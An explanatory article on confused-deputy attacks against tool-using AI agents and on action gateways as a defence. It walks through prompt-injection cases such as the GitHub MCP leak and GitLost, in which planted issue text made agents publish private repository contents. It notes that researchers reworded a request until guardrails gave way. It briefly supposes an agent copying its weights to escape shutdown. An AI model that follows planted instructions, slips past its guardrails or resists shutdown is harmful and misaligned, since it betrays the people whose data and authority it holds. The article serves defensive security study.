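# Can action gateways stop confused deputy attacks on AI agents?

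## Tool-using agents and the gateways around them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as sending an email, changing a customer record or making a payment. The agent needs authority to do this, usually through keys and passwords that belong to a person or a company. It also needs to read material, much of which comes from people who don't have that authority. In a confused deputy attack, an outsider exploits this combination by getting a program to use its own legitimate authority for a party that lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 article about a misled compiler.

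An action gateway is a component outside the model that intercepts each action the agent proposes and allows, refuses or changes it before it takes effect. Software companies now sell these gateways, and security researchers have proposed many more. How well a gateway protects against confused deputy attacks depends on which actions reach it and what information comes with them.

### How an agent acts

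A language model produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that sets out the tool's arguments and their types. The application sends this list to the model with the user's message. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the application extracts the tool name and argument values, runs the matching code, and sends the output back to the model with the conversation so far. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason.

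A tool call contains little information. The sample in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has only an identifier, a tool name (`get_weather`), and two argument values (San Francisco and Celsius). It doesn't record who wanted the weather or which sentence in the conversation prompted the request.

Unless the developer adds more, agent software makes few checks on a tool call before running it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public source code of two popular families of agent-building software, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. LangChain looks up the tool by name, in common cases checks that the arguments have the right shape, and runs the tool. None of the audited products checks by default whether the agent may use the particular argument values in the call.

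The software that runs the tool also holds the credential, a secret such as a payment key that a service accepts as proof of authority. The model does not need to receive the credential. Withholding it keeps it out of the model's output but does not prevent misuse, because the software attaches the credential to whatever call the model writes.

### Principals, tokens and MCP

In computer security, a principal is the person, organisation or program on whose authority an action is taken. Saltzer and Schroeder's standard 1975 reference, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, also treats the principal as the entity accountable for the action. When a shop's agent issues a refund, the shop is the principal, whatever text led the model to propose it.

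Many services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for someone without that person's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. The user logs in to a server that the photo site trusts, then approves the request. That server gives the printing service an access token, a string that represents limited permission. Every token has a lifetime and a scope, the range of access it permits. One scope might allow reading files and another writing them.

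Scopes of this sort are coarse, and so are the restricted keys that Stripe's customers can give an agent. Mellafe Zuvic found that, within the key's limits, the public toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency or customer the model supplies.

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced this open protocol in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group. A host application such as Claude Desktop connects to one or more MCP servers, each of which offers tools. The project's main software libraries were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

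Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the protocol's rules on credentials. Authorization is optional, but when a remote server uses it, every request must carry an OAuth token, and the server must confirm that the issuer intended the token only for that server. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate with the host through standard input and output take their credentials from the local environment instead. The protocol's checks establish that a genuine client is calling with a genuine token. An agent that has picked up a stranger's instruction passes them too, because its token remains genuine.

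### Where outsiders' text enters

In indirect prompt injection, a stranger plants instructions in ordinary content that the agent reads. The kinds of content Mellafe Zuvic lists are retrieved documents, web pages, email bodies, support tickets, product descriptions, the output of earlier tool calls and messages from other agents. The application puts all of it into the same conversation as the user's request.

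In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in the CV, and the model acts on it as though it came from the recruiter. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed that with queries that keep commands and data apart, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next one. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can the database flaw, and advises them to limit the system's actions with safeguards that do not rely on a model.

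Training does make a difference. Mellafe Zuvic measured 27 models on injections that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19%. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. These are rates of attempted calls, which the test software kept from having any real effect. They also come from one researcher's own scenarios, each a single exchange, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in deployed systems. But a developer who cannot rely on a model never to attempt a forbidden action has to decide what happens when it does. Early in the year, official guidance was still at the consultation stage, with NIST (2026), the US standards institute, taking comments until April on how to identify and authorize agents and how to limit prompt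 injection.

### What a gateway does

The model can act only through the software that runs its tool calls, so that software is a natural place for a check. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, written to explain Amazon's own gateway product, considers the alternatives. It argues that rules in the prompt are as open to injection as the rest of the prompt, and that checks in the code of each agent or tool are sturdier but end up scattered across many programs, which makes them hard to audit. Amazon benefits if customers conclude that they need a central gateway, but the objection to rules in the prompt doesn't depend on Amazon's word, because it follows from the lack of separation that David C describes.

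A gateway receives the proposed call before the tool does, decides whether to allow it, and then forwards it or returns a refusal. The part that decides is called the policy decision point and the part that enforces the decision is called the policy enforcement point, and they are often separate programs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage clusters of servers. Its gateway puts the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and details of the session into a structured request and sends it to a policy engine, which holds the rules and returns a decision. This split lets one set of rules serve many gateways. It also makes it easier to tell whether an attack succeeded because the call reached the tool by another route or because the rule was wrong.

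*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a gateway that receives the agent's identity separately from the arguments the model writes, so the model cannot use those arguments to select a more lenient policy. The tool's response also passes back through the gateway. The paper warns against relying on a shortened tool list, because calls to a hidden tool still need a check if the tool would run when called.

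The gateway is usually a library inside the application, a proxy on the same machine, or a central service on the network.

A library has direct access to the arguments and the session, but it shares a process with the code it checks, and it can't check a tool that the developer forgets to wrap. A local proxy runs as a separate process and works only if the application sends its tool traffic through it. A central gateway can apply one policy to all of an organisation's agents, provided their calls cross the network. Calls to an MCP server on the user's own machine may not cross it. Calls to web search and other tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers don't cross it either, and the developer's application is usually informed of such a call only after it has run.

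Mellafe Zuvic argues that a gateway's placement makes no difference to security as long as every call with a side effect passes through the gateway and the policy stays out of the model's reach. That is true, but the placements differ mainly in how hard those two conditions are to meet, and the paper's tests cover only the library version.

The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes central gateways easier to run. Requests over HTTP now carry the method and tool name in their headers, so a gateway can route and authorize calls without parsing the message body. In MCP's published sample request, the argument values stay in the body. A gateway that read only those headers could tell a search from a payment, but not one payee from another.

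### The reference monitor

The idea of a single checkpoint for every access is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel worried most about a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. To guard against such a user, the panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

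Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that puts the idea into practice:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works correctly or that it always runs.

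A Honeywell computer of the time had hardware that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the confinement lapsed whenever the operating system was working on the program's behalf. If the operating system is counted as doing the checking at those times, the check was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to test completely.

Size is less of a problem for a gateway that compares a few argument values with a list, but small programs have bugs too. An early version of ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's gateway, capped payments but let through an amount with the special value "not a number". The call passed because a naive check of whether that value exceeds the cap returns false. Zuvic's suite of 48 hostile test cases exposed the mistake.

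### A payout to a stranger's account

In an example adapted from Mellafe Zuvic, an agent handles payments for a merchant and holds the merchant's payment key. One of its tools changes the bank account that receives the merchant's payouts. The agent reads a document in which an outsider has planted a request to send payouts to a new account, which belongs to a stranger. The request is made to look like routine finance business. The model writes a call to the payout tool with the stranger's account as the argument.

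The call names a real tool, passes an argument of the right type, and uses a genuine key that covers changes to payout details. Anderson's table would also allow it, because the agent is running on the merchant's behalf and the merchant may change its own payout account. When Mellafe Zuvic submitted a fixed call of this kind to LangChain's default machinery, with a simulated payment service behind it, the change went through. ScopeGate refused the identical call because the operator had given it a list of the merchant's verified accounts and the stranger's account was not on it.

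Suppose the merchant really has changed banks and asks the agent to update the account. The model writes the same call with a different number. The new account is not on the list, so ScopeGate refuses this call too until someone adds the account. The honest request differs from the planted one in where the account number came from and who asked for the change, but neither fact appears in the call.

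Whether a gateway can stop the attack therefore depends on three conditions. The check must run on every action that has an effect. Neither the agent nor an outsider who steers it can be able to alter the check, its policy or the information it works from. The gateway must also have the facts it needs to decide correctly. The first two are Anderson's requirements in a new setting, while the third requires more than a sound mechanism. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing rules about agents' tool calls, describes a monitor that looks up a recipient's address in a directory, as its rule requires. If an attacker has compromised the directory, the monitor follows the rule correctly and approves the wrong address. *Kairos* (2026) argues more generally that whether an action is authorized often depends on the origin of the request, which a monitor can only approximate, and on the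 user's intent, which nobody can write down fully in advance. A gateway that can only allow or refuse actions will then block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

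## The confused deputy and ambient authority

### The compiler and the billing file

An access check can run on every request, with no tampering, and still approve a request it should deny. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had also adapted the compiler to collect statistics about which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records,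 in a file called BILL.

A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had the licence, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

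The operating system's check followed its rules correctly, because the licence covered every file in SYSX. Nobody had bypassed the check or changed its rules.

Hardy considers several fixes to the compiler. It could refuse to write output to another directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when programmers wrote the output code, and someone with proper access to it might want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler for each new one.

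A narrower licence covering only STAT would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics.

The compiler's code for writing output was correct until Tymshare granted the licence. To notice the error, someone would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file. Each new operating system rule that let programs open files in new kinds of situations created holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs that people used legitimately. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

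Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running with two sets of authority, the user's and, through the licence, Tymshare's. The programmers meant it to write statistics under the licence and debugging output under the user's authority, but it had no way to specify which authority each request to the operating system relied on.

Tymshare then added a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could now ask to open the output file on the user's authority alone, so the request would fail if the user had named BILL as the output file. This fixed the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, the system had permissions other than file access, and Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the call. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, references that both identify a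 file and carry the right to write to it.

### Authority that nobody selects

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call authority "ambient" if a program can exercise it by naming an object and an operation, without specifying which permission it relies on. A name here is anything that identifies the object without carrying permission to use it, such as a file name or an account number.

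Their analogy is a building with no keys, where each door opens by itself for the right people. The Unix operating system controls access to files this way. A program names the file it needs to open but presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under.

Ambient authority can be narrow. A program that may write to only one file still has ambient authority over that file if naming the file is enough to use that authority. The danger arises when one party designates the object, meaning it picks which object an operation applies to, and another party's permission opens it. The designating party then gains access that nobody meant to give. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name BILL and the company's licence opened the file.

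A tool call has the same form, with the tool name as the operation and the argument values picking out the objects. The authority is still ambient even though the payment service receives an explicit credential, because the model never selects that credential for a purpose. The software that runs the call attaches the same credential whether the merchant or a stranger prompted it. Miller and colleagues describe a similar mistake with physical keys. Someone who tries every key on the ring can still open a door for the wrong person, even though the keys are distinct. Software that picks a key by tool name also matches the key to the door without considering the reason for opening it.

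Tymshare's repair is harder to copy in an agent. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could choose the authority for each in advance. An agent's calls don't come from separate lines like these, so its programmers can't do the same. If the model had to label each call with whose authority it relied on, the planted text it had already read could influence the label as easily as the call.

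Something outside the model would have to make the choice. David C reports a rule of this kind from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, under which a model that processes information from some party has its privileges reduced to that party's. An agent that had read a stranger's document could then do only what the stranger could do, and the payout change would fail, as the request for BILL should have. But the agent also couldn't pay a stranger's invoice after reading it, and paying such invoices is often its job.

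*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between agents and the older cases. The agent's decisions depend on its prompt and are probabilistic. Authority passes through a chain of people, programs and services. And the attacker's request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response instead of as an explicit call. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The inbox agent passes this instruction to a finance agent without the restriction that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can confirm which program is calling, but it cannot detect that an email led the inbox agent to exceed what the user had authorized.

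### Neighbouring failures

Not every misuse of authority by an agent involves a confused deputy. When Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, opened a discussion of terms on a capability-systems mailing list, Mark Miller replied that the confused deputy is one of many bugs in which someone ends up with more authority than anyone intended. The related bugs need different remedies.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which analyses gaps in how multi-agent systems handle identity and permissions, lists credential theft as a separate threat from confused deputy attacks. In credential theft, the attacker copies a token from an agent or a tool and replays it from somewhere else, so a gateway in front of the agent never receives the request. In a confused deputy attack, no token is stolen and the agent makes the request itself.

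An agent with too much permission can also do harm without an attacker. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that, when asked for recipes, looks up the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions. It has access to the database, but the request gave it no reason to look there. Removing excess permission limits the damage a confused deputy attack can do, but does not prevent the attack, as STAT showed. An agent whose only permission was to change the merchant's payout account could still change it for a stranger.

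Prompt injection can succeed against a program that has no permissions for an attacker to misuse. For example, hidden text on a web page can lead a chatbot without tools to write a false summary of the page. The page's author has controlled the output, but the chatbot has not used anyone's permissions on the author's behalf. A person who believes the summary may do something harmful, but a gateway on tool calls has nothing to check because the chatbot makes none.

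Finally, a model might pursue aims of its own. Siu and colleagues imagine a cooking agent that copies its model weights to an outside server to avoid being shut down. No outsider instructed the agent, so a gateway that looked for an outsider's influence on the call would find nothing. A different kind of gateway may still be able to block the copying. Mellafe Zuvic points out that ScopeGate would refuse a payout to an unlisted account whether the call came from planted text or from a backdoor someone had trained into the model.

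### Whether a document's author counts as a caller

Hardy's user ran the compiler and gave it a file name, but the stranger in the payout example never runs the merchant's agent, has no account on it, and may not know which agent will read the document. A reader could reasonably object that this is a different kind of attack and that calling the agent a deputy stretches the term.

For Siu and colleagues, a confused deputy attack requires an authenticated user who asks for something that the agent may access but the user may not. If R is the set of permitted pairs, then (agent, target) is in R but (user, target) is not. In their example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee cannot open the personnel database, but the agent can and does. They class planted text separately, as indirect prompt injection. The payout example would not meet their definition, because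 the agent's user is the merchant, who may change its own payout account.

The distinction affects which fixes work. Quarkslab, a security company, built a deliberately flawed medical assistant to show the problem. A tester logged in as one patient asked for another patient's history by number, and the assistant returned it. An instruction in the system prompt to use only the logged-in patient's records stopped this direct request. But the tester then got the other patient's record again by sending the assistant a web page with hidden instructions.

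Quarkslab's fix added a few lines of code to the tool to compare the requested patient number with the logged-in patient's. An even shorter version took the number from the login session and did not let the model supply one. Either version works against both the hidden instructions and the direct request, because in both attacks the logged-in patient had no right to the other record.

The same repair fails in the payout example. The session and the payout account both belong to the merchant, so the comparison succeeds. The objection is therefore based on a real difference. Checking the user's permissions protects against a user who asks for too much, but not against an outsider whose text reaches an agent working for a fully authorized user.

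An attack can still be a confused deputy attack when the attacker is not a caller in Hardy's sense. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) counts cross-site request forgery as a common example. Someone visits a malicious web page while logged in to another site, such as a bank. The page makes the browser send the bank a request, and the browser attaches the visitor's cookie, which the bank accepts as proof of identity. The page's author has no account on the browser and no session with the bank. The visitor only loaded the page, much as an agent loads a document.

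The objection is stronger under the definition from Miller and colleagues, in which a deputy is a program that manages authority from several sources. The stranger lends the agent no authority, whereas Hardy's user lent the compiler some. But this is only an extreme version of the same situation. The stranger's request should fail because the stranger has no authority, but it succeeds because the agent's software attaches the merchant's key.

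Alan Karp, another participant in the discussion that Nicol started, gives an example that makes direct calls seem less important. Only a web server and its administrator have permission to read the file behind a home page. Anyone can still see its contents, as intended, by sending the server a request, because the server reads the file and passes the text on. Karp uses "permission" for what a party may invoke directly and "authority" for everything it can bring about through others. In these terms, a stranger who may send email to an inbox has authority over whatever an agent will do in response, whether or not anyone planned it.

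*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, also treats planted web content as a confused deputy problem. In older cases the deputy could not tell which principal it was serving, but according to the paper, an agent cannot tell what its principal intended. This fits the payout example well, since the merchant is the only principal with any authority there. The distinction makes little difference to a gateway, because the tool call contains neither the source of the account number nor a record of what the merchant asked for.

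### A test for confused deputy attacks

Rajani and colleagues give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. The definition does not depend on who called whom.

They define it for a small programming language. Each memory cell has an owner, and owners are ranked by trust. Code may write to a cell only if it runs at the owner's level or higher. A program is a series of commands, each with its own level, and one gap where an adversary can insert any code that runs at the adversary's level. The adversary influences the deputy by writing to low-ranked cells that the deputy later reads.

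Let r be a protected cell that the adversary would like to change. Write F(a, r) for the final value of r when the whole program runs with adversary code a in the gap. Write D(b, r) for the final value of r when adversary code b runs alone, with no deputy to help. All runs start from the same memory, and only runs that finish count. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every a and every protected r, at least one of these conditions holds:

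1. The adversary has no influence: F(a′, r) = F(a, r) for every alternative code a′.
2. The adversary needs no deputy: D(b, r) = F(a, r) for some code b.

An attack is therefore a run in which the adversary affects the final value of a protected cell and could not have put that value there directly.

In the payout example, r is the merchant's payout setting, which starts as M, the merchant's own account. S is the stranger's account. The setting stays at M if the inbox contains a harmless document but becomes S if it contains the planted one, so the stranger has influence. Working alone, the stranger cannot log in to the payment service, so D(b, r) is M whatever the stranger tries. S differs from M and neither condition holds, so the change counts as an attack.

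Taken literally, the test also counts many things people want as attacks. Tymshare's compiler was supposed to let users affect the billing file, since a larger program should cost more to compile. Users could not write to that file directly, so even an ordinary bill would fail the test. Rajani and colleagues handle this through endorsement, a deliberate decision to let untrusted input influence a protected action. The programmer marks the billing command as endorsed, and the test then applies only to the parts of the program between endorsed commands. A merchant who wants an agent to pay invoices must make a similar decision, because whoever writes an invoice always influences the payment.

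It is hard to say in general which influences deserve endorsement. Siu and colleagues excuse an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's task. For example, a cook who asks an agent to follow an online recipe wants it to use the recipe's oven temperature. But Siu and colleagues call it a violation when a recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment methods to use for the ingredients, even though the purchase serves the task. Their combined formula does not match that verdict, because its condition on sources is met whenever the action serves the task, and the choice of payment method would pass that condition. The planted payout request exploits the same uncertainty about what serves a task, because it looks like routine finance business.

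The test is also hard to apply to a language model. The deputies in the paper are fixed programs that always produce the same result from the same input. A model's output can vary between identical runs, so F would have to stand for a probability distribution instead of a single value. Any text in the conversation may shift those probabilities a little. If every shift counted as influence, almost everything an agent wrote after reading an outsider's document would fail the first condition.

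A gateway could not run the test anyway, because it receives one call from one run, and the test compares what happened with what would have happened if the adversary had written something else. The definition is useful as a goal for gateways, but a gateway needs a practical substitute for the test, such as the labels that Rajani and colleagues attach to values to record their origin.

### Four routes to the payout account

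Rajani and colleagues work through four small programs in which an adversary succeeds. Each has a counterpart in the merchant's agent.

In the program closest to Hardy's story, the adversary supplies the target. The deputy reads the identity of an output cell from a place where the adversary can write, compiles some source code, and puts the result in that cell. The adversary names a cell that only the deputy may change. Similarly, suppose the merchant asks the agent to copy a supplier's bank details from an invoice into the supplier's record. Text planted by the stranger leads the model to name the merchant's own payout setting as the record to update instead.

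The adversary can also supply the value. Here the deputy always writes to the same protected cell, but it copies the contents from a cell that the adversary controls. Rajani and colleagues compare this to an attacker who gets a web server to put harmful input into a database. Mellafe Zuvic's version of the payout example is also of this kind, because the merchant's key determines whose payout setting changes and the stranger supplies the new account number. Someone who thinks about where the money goes might call that account the target instead of the value. The right label depends on which object one wants to protect, and one must choose that object before applying the test.

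Another program writes either 41 or 42 to a protected cell, depending on a true-or-false value that the adversary sets. Both numbers are in the deputy's own code, so the adversary only influences which one is written. Suppose the merchant has two verified bank accounts and is about to close one of them. Text planted by a stranger leads the agent to switch payouts to that account. The stranger did not supply either account number and receives no money, but the payouts may not reach the merchant. Checking against a list of verified accounts would not reveal the problem, because both accounts belong on it.

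In the last route, the deputy already holds a reference to a protected cell, stored before the program starts in the place where the deputy looks up its destination. The adversary supplies only the contents, and the deputy writes them to that cell. In the merchant's case, an earlier task might have left a shortcut to the payout setting in the agent's workspace. The agent then uses the shortcut to save an account number from the stranger's document. The stranger never names the payout setting and doesn't need to know that the shortcut exists.

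Rajani and colleagues call the designation explicit when the adversary gives the deputy a reference to the target. They call it implicit in the other three programs, where the deputy already has the reference. In their model, capabilities reliably stop only attacks with explicit designation.

The four routes produce suspicious tool calls that look different to someone writing a gateway's rules. If the stranger supplied the target or the value, the arguments may contain an unfamiliar identifier, such as the stranger's account number. If the stranger swayed a choice between two approved accounts, every identifier in the call is familiar. With a stored shortcut, the call may contain only the shortcut's name, so the gateway would have to look up what it points to before applying any rule about payout settings.

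### Why the access check does not help

Rajani and colleagues run their programs under ordinary access control. The language checks every write and allows it if the running code's level is at least as high as that of the cell's owner.

They prove that this check prevents code from changing any cell it lacks the authority to change. But the check also accepts every attack in the paper. The paper's summary compares ten example programs. Five are harmless, and five contain confused deputy attacks: the four above and a fuller version of the compiler with its billing file. Access control lets all ten run to completion. It cannot separate the attacks from the harmless programs because the deputy has the authority to make each write.

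The failure in this model is hard to blame on a weak mechanism. The check is a single comparison built into the language's execution rules, so no program can skip or alter it. It meets Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor about as fully as any check could. Tymshare's file rules, with their fourteen logical operators, were much harder to analyse, but simpler rules about which programs may write which files would not have saved the billing records.

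The result applies to checks that consider only which code is running and which cell it is trying to write. A gateway that checks only whether the agent may use the payout tool on the merchant's account will therefore approve the attack every time, however well its engineers build it. The proof does not rule out gateways that check more. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, for example, also checks the value, which is how it refuses the stranger's account.

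Companies often give an agent its own identity, list the tools that identity may use, and check every call centrally against that list. This limits the damage from an attack, because the agent can't use tools that aren't on the list. But if a tool is on the list, the check allows the call whether the request came from the merchant or a stranger.

### Leaks that the test misses

Rajani and colleagues cover only writes. They say that permission to read matters in practice but leave it aside, and their language lets any code read any cell to which it holds a read reference. Their test concerns the final values of protected cells, so it cannot detect the harm when a deputy only reveals information. For example, it would miss the harm when Quarkslab's medical assistant showed one patient's history to another without changing any records.

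Many attacks on agents end in a leak. *Silent Egress* describes a case in which a user asks an agent to fetch a web page, and text on the page leads the agent to send private data out in a further web request. The agent has legitimate access to the network but uses it on behalf of the page's author. A test about writes often fails to catch the leak at its destination, even though the outgoing request writes something there.

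Suppose the merchant's agent can read a private customer list and post comments on a public web page, where the stranger can also post comments. Planted text leads the agent to post the customer list as a comment.

The two objects to check are the customer list and the public page. The list has not changed, and the stranger had no influence on its contents, so it meets the first condition. The page has changed, and the stranger did influence it, so it must meet the second condition, which holds if some adversary code b would have left the page in the same final state. Such code exists, because the stranger can post any comment, including one that consists of exactly those names and addresses. The stranger does not know them, but the definition requires only that the code exist, not that the stranger be able to write it. Both objects therefore pass, and the test finds no attack.

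If the agent had posted the list on the merchant's own website, where the stranger cannot write, the same test would have found an attack because the website changed. It would have done so even if the comment had been a harmless joke.

To catch the leak, a rule has to check where information comes from as well as where it goes. Siu and colleagues propose such a rule, called "data isolation". For every source s of the text in a tool call and every destination s′ that receives it, the pair (s, s′) must be in the set of permitted flows. If that set contains no flow from the customer list to the public page, the agent's comment breaks the rule, regardless of what the stranger could have posted there.

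A gateway can apply this rule only if it can detect that the comment's text came from the customer list, but the tool call contains only the text, not where it came from. The gateway could compare each comment with the list and catch an exact copy. Detection would be harder if the model had summarised, translated or encoded the list before posting.

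## Documented attacks on agents that held valid credentials

Security researchers have produced leaks of this kind in widely used products. Three well-documented cases involve GitHub, where developers store code in repositories that can be private or public. Anyone on GitHub can usually post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, so an agent that reads these issues is reading text from strangers.

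Researchers staged all three attacks themselves. Evidence of harm to real victims is much thinner.

### One account for public and private code

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes an attack on an agent that combined Claude Desktop with GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, and gave the agent access to all of them by connecting the server to the account.

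They then posted an issue with planted instructions on the public repository. Acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues there. The agent read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories, and copied it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. The pull request revealed details of private projects, the demonstration user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

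The agent used the account owner's authority throughout. The owner could read the private repositories and write to the public one, so each request was authorized under GitHub's permissions. In a real attack, the issue's author and anyone else who viewed the pull request would have seen the private information.

By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to approve each tool call. An attentive user might have wondered why a question about a game's issues required opening private repositories. But Invariant Labs observed that many users choose to have every call approved automatically. Claude 4 Opus's training did not prevent the attack either, although the model was very recent at the time.

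Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server, because the server had worked as designed. The company proposed a gateway rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, which its own product can enforce. The gateway records which repository earlier calls named and blocks any call that names a different one. In the demonstration, the agent began with the Pacman repository, so the gateway would have blocked the next call before any private text reached the model.

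To apply this rule, the gateway only has to store the repository names that already appear in the call arguments. It needs no information about who wrote the issue or what the owner wanted. However, the rule also blocks legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one of the owner's repositories to another. Because the sample rule compares only repository calls, an agent with an email tool could still read a private repository and email its contents to a stranger.

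GitHub's MCP server by itself provided private data, exposed the agent to malicious instructions, and let it send data out. Willison had worried about people combining several MCP servers that might each do one of these things.

### The gateway in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub later built a gateway into GitHub Agentic Workflows, an agent product it released as a preview in February 2026. A team describes a job in plain English, and an agent does it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as someone assigning an issue to a developer. The agent runs unattended, so no user approves its calls.

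GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) describes a system designed on the assumption that the agent will misbehave. The agent runs in an isolated container without the credentials for its tools. A gateway in a separate container holds those credentials and starts the tool servers. A firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can contact.

The agent can read from GitHub through the gateway but can't write to it directly, so it puts proposed changes in a buffer. After the agent finishes, other software discards any kind of change that the workflow's author did not permit, limits the number of changes, and removes unwanted content such as web links and secrets. Separate jobs with write permission then make the remaining changes.

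GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes two further checks. An integrity filter in the gateway removes content from insufficiently trusted authors before the model reads it. A second AI agent later inspects the buffered output for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations, and can stop the run before anything is published.

Few agents are as well protected as the one targeted in the attack that Noma Security disclosed on 6 July. The agent never holds the credentials for its tools, and it has no permission to publish anything itself. Faults in gateway software can undermine this design, but the attack did not rely on such a fault.

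### How GitLost worked

Levi's *GitLost* describes Noma's attack on a workflow that ran whenever someone assigned an issue. The workflow's agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. It also had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

The researchers wrote an issue that looked like routine business from a sales executive. After the issue was assigned to a developer, the agent fetched the README files from one public and one private repository and posted their contents in a comment anyone could read.

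The organisation granted the authority through a token that could read the private repository. An outsider who wrote such an issue could have read the private file's contents, as could anyone else who visited the page. Nobody lost anything in the demonstration because the researchers owned the repositories and the private file held only a short test description.

MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces the settings from the researchers' public repository. The gateway's read token could not change anything on GitHub. The workflow permitted no writes except adding a comment, and the rule for comments accepted any content.

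The write rule allowed the agent's comment because adding a comment was a permitted action and the agent had proposed only one. The rule did not check where the comment's text had come from, so it would have treated a page of private source code the same way as a polite acknowledgement.

The gateway needed to detect that some of the text came from a private repository and that the comment would be public. Both facts were available within the system, since the private file passed through the gateway on its way to the agent and the comment was a reply to a public issue. But no rule in the published settings connected the two facts.

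GitLost closely resembles the earlier example of a customer list posted as a public comment. Rajani and colleagues' formal test would miss it for the same reason. Siu and colleagues' data isolation rule would catch it only if the gateway could still identify the text as private.

### Why the other checks did not help

The firewall could not stop the leak because the comment never left GitHub. Secret removal did not help either. According to GitHub, the part that protects the workflow's own files searches for the exact values of secrets the workflow uses, such as tokens. An ordinary paragraph from a private README does not match any of these values.

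The remaining protection relied on a model's judgement. Levi reports that GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak and that the researchers varied their request until one version worked. It is unclear which guardrail failed. Levi says the successful wording led the model to reframe its output instead of refusing, so the failure may have been in the agent's own model. MCP Directory attributes it to the second AI agent, which inspects the output. In either case, an attacker who receives a refusal can post another issue.

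It is harder to explain why the integrity filter did not remove the issue. By default, GitHub lets the agent read issues on public repositories only from owners, members, collaborators and a few other trusted accounts, so the filter should have removed a stranger's issue. The settings that MCP Directory reproduces take the minimum trust level from a variable, so they do not show the level in force.

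The researchers owned the repository, so they may have posted the issue from an account that the filter trusted. In that case, the attack would have been harder for a stranger than the disclosure suggests. Alternatively, the text may have reached the agent in the event that started the workflow, without a tool call for the gateway to filter.

An outsider would also have had to get the workflow to start, which in this case happened when the issue was assigned. Levi writes that an automation assigned it, while MCP Directory reports that the researchers did. An outsider would have depended on the organisation's staff or software to assign the issue, although Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers.

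### The dispute over the token

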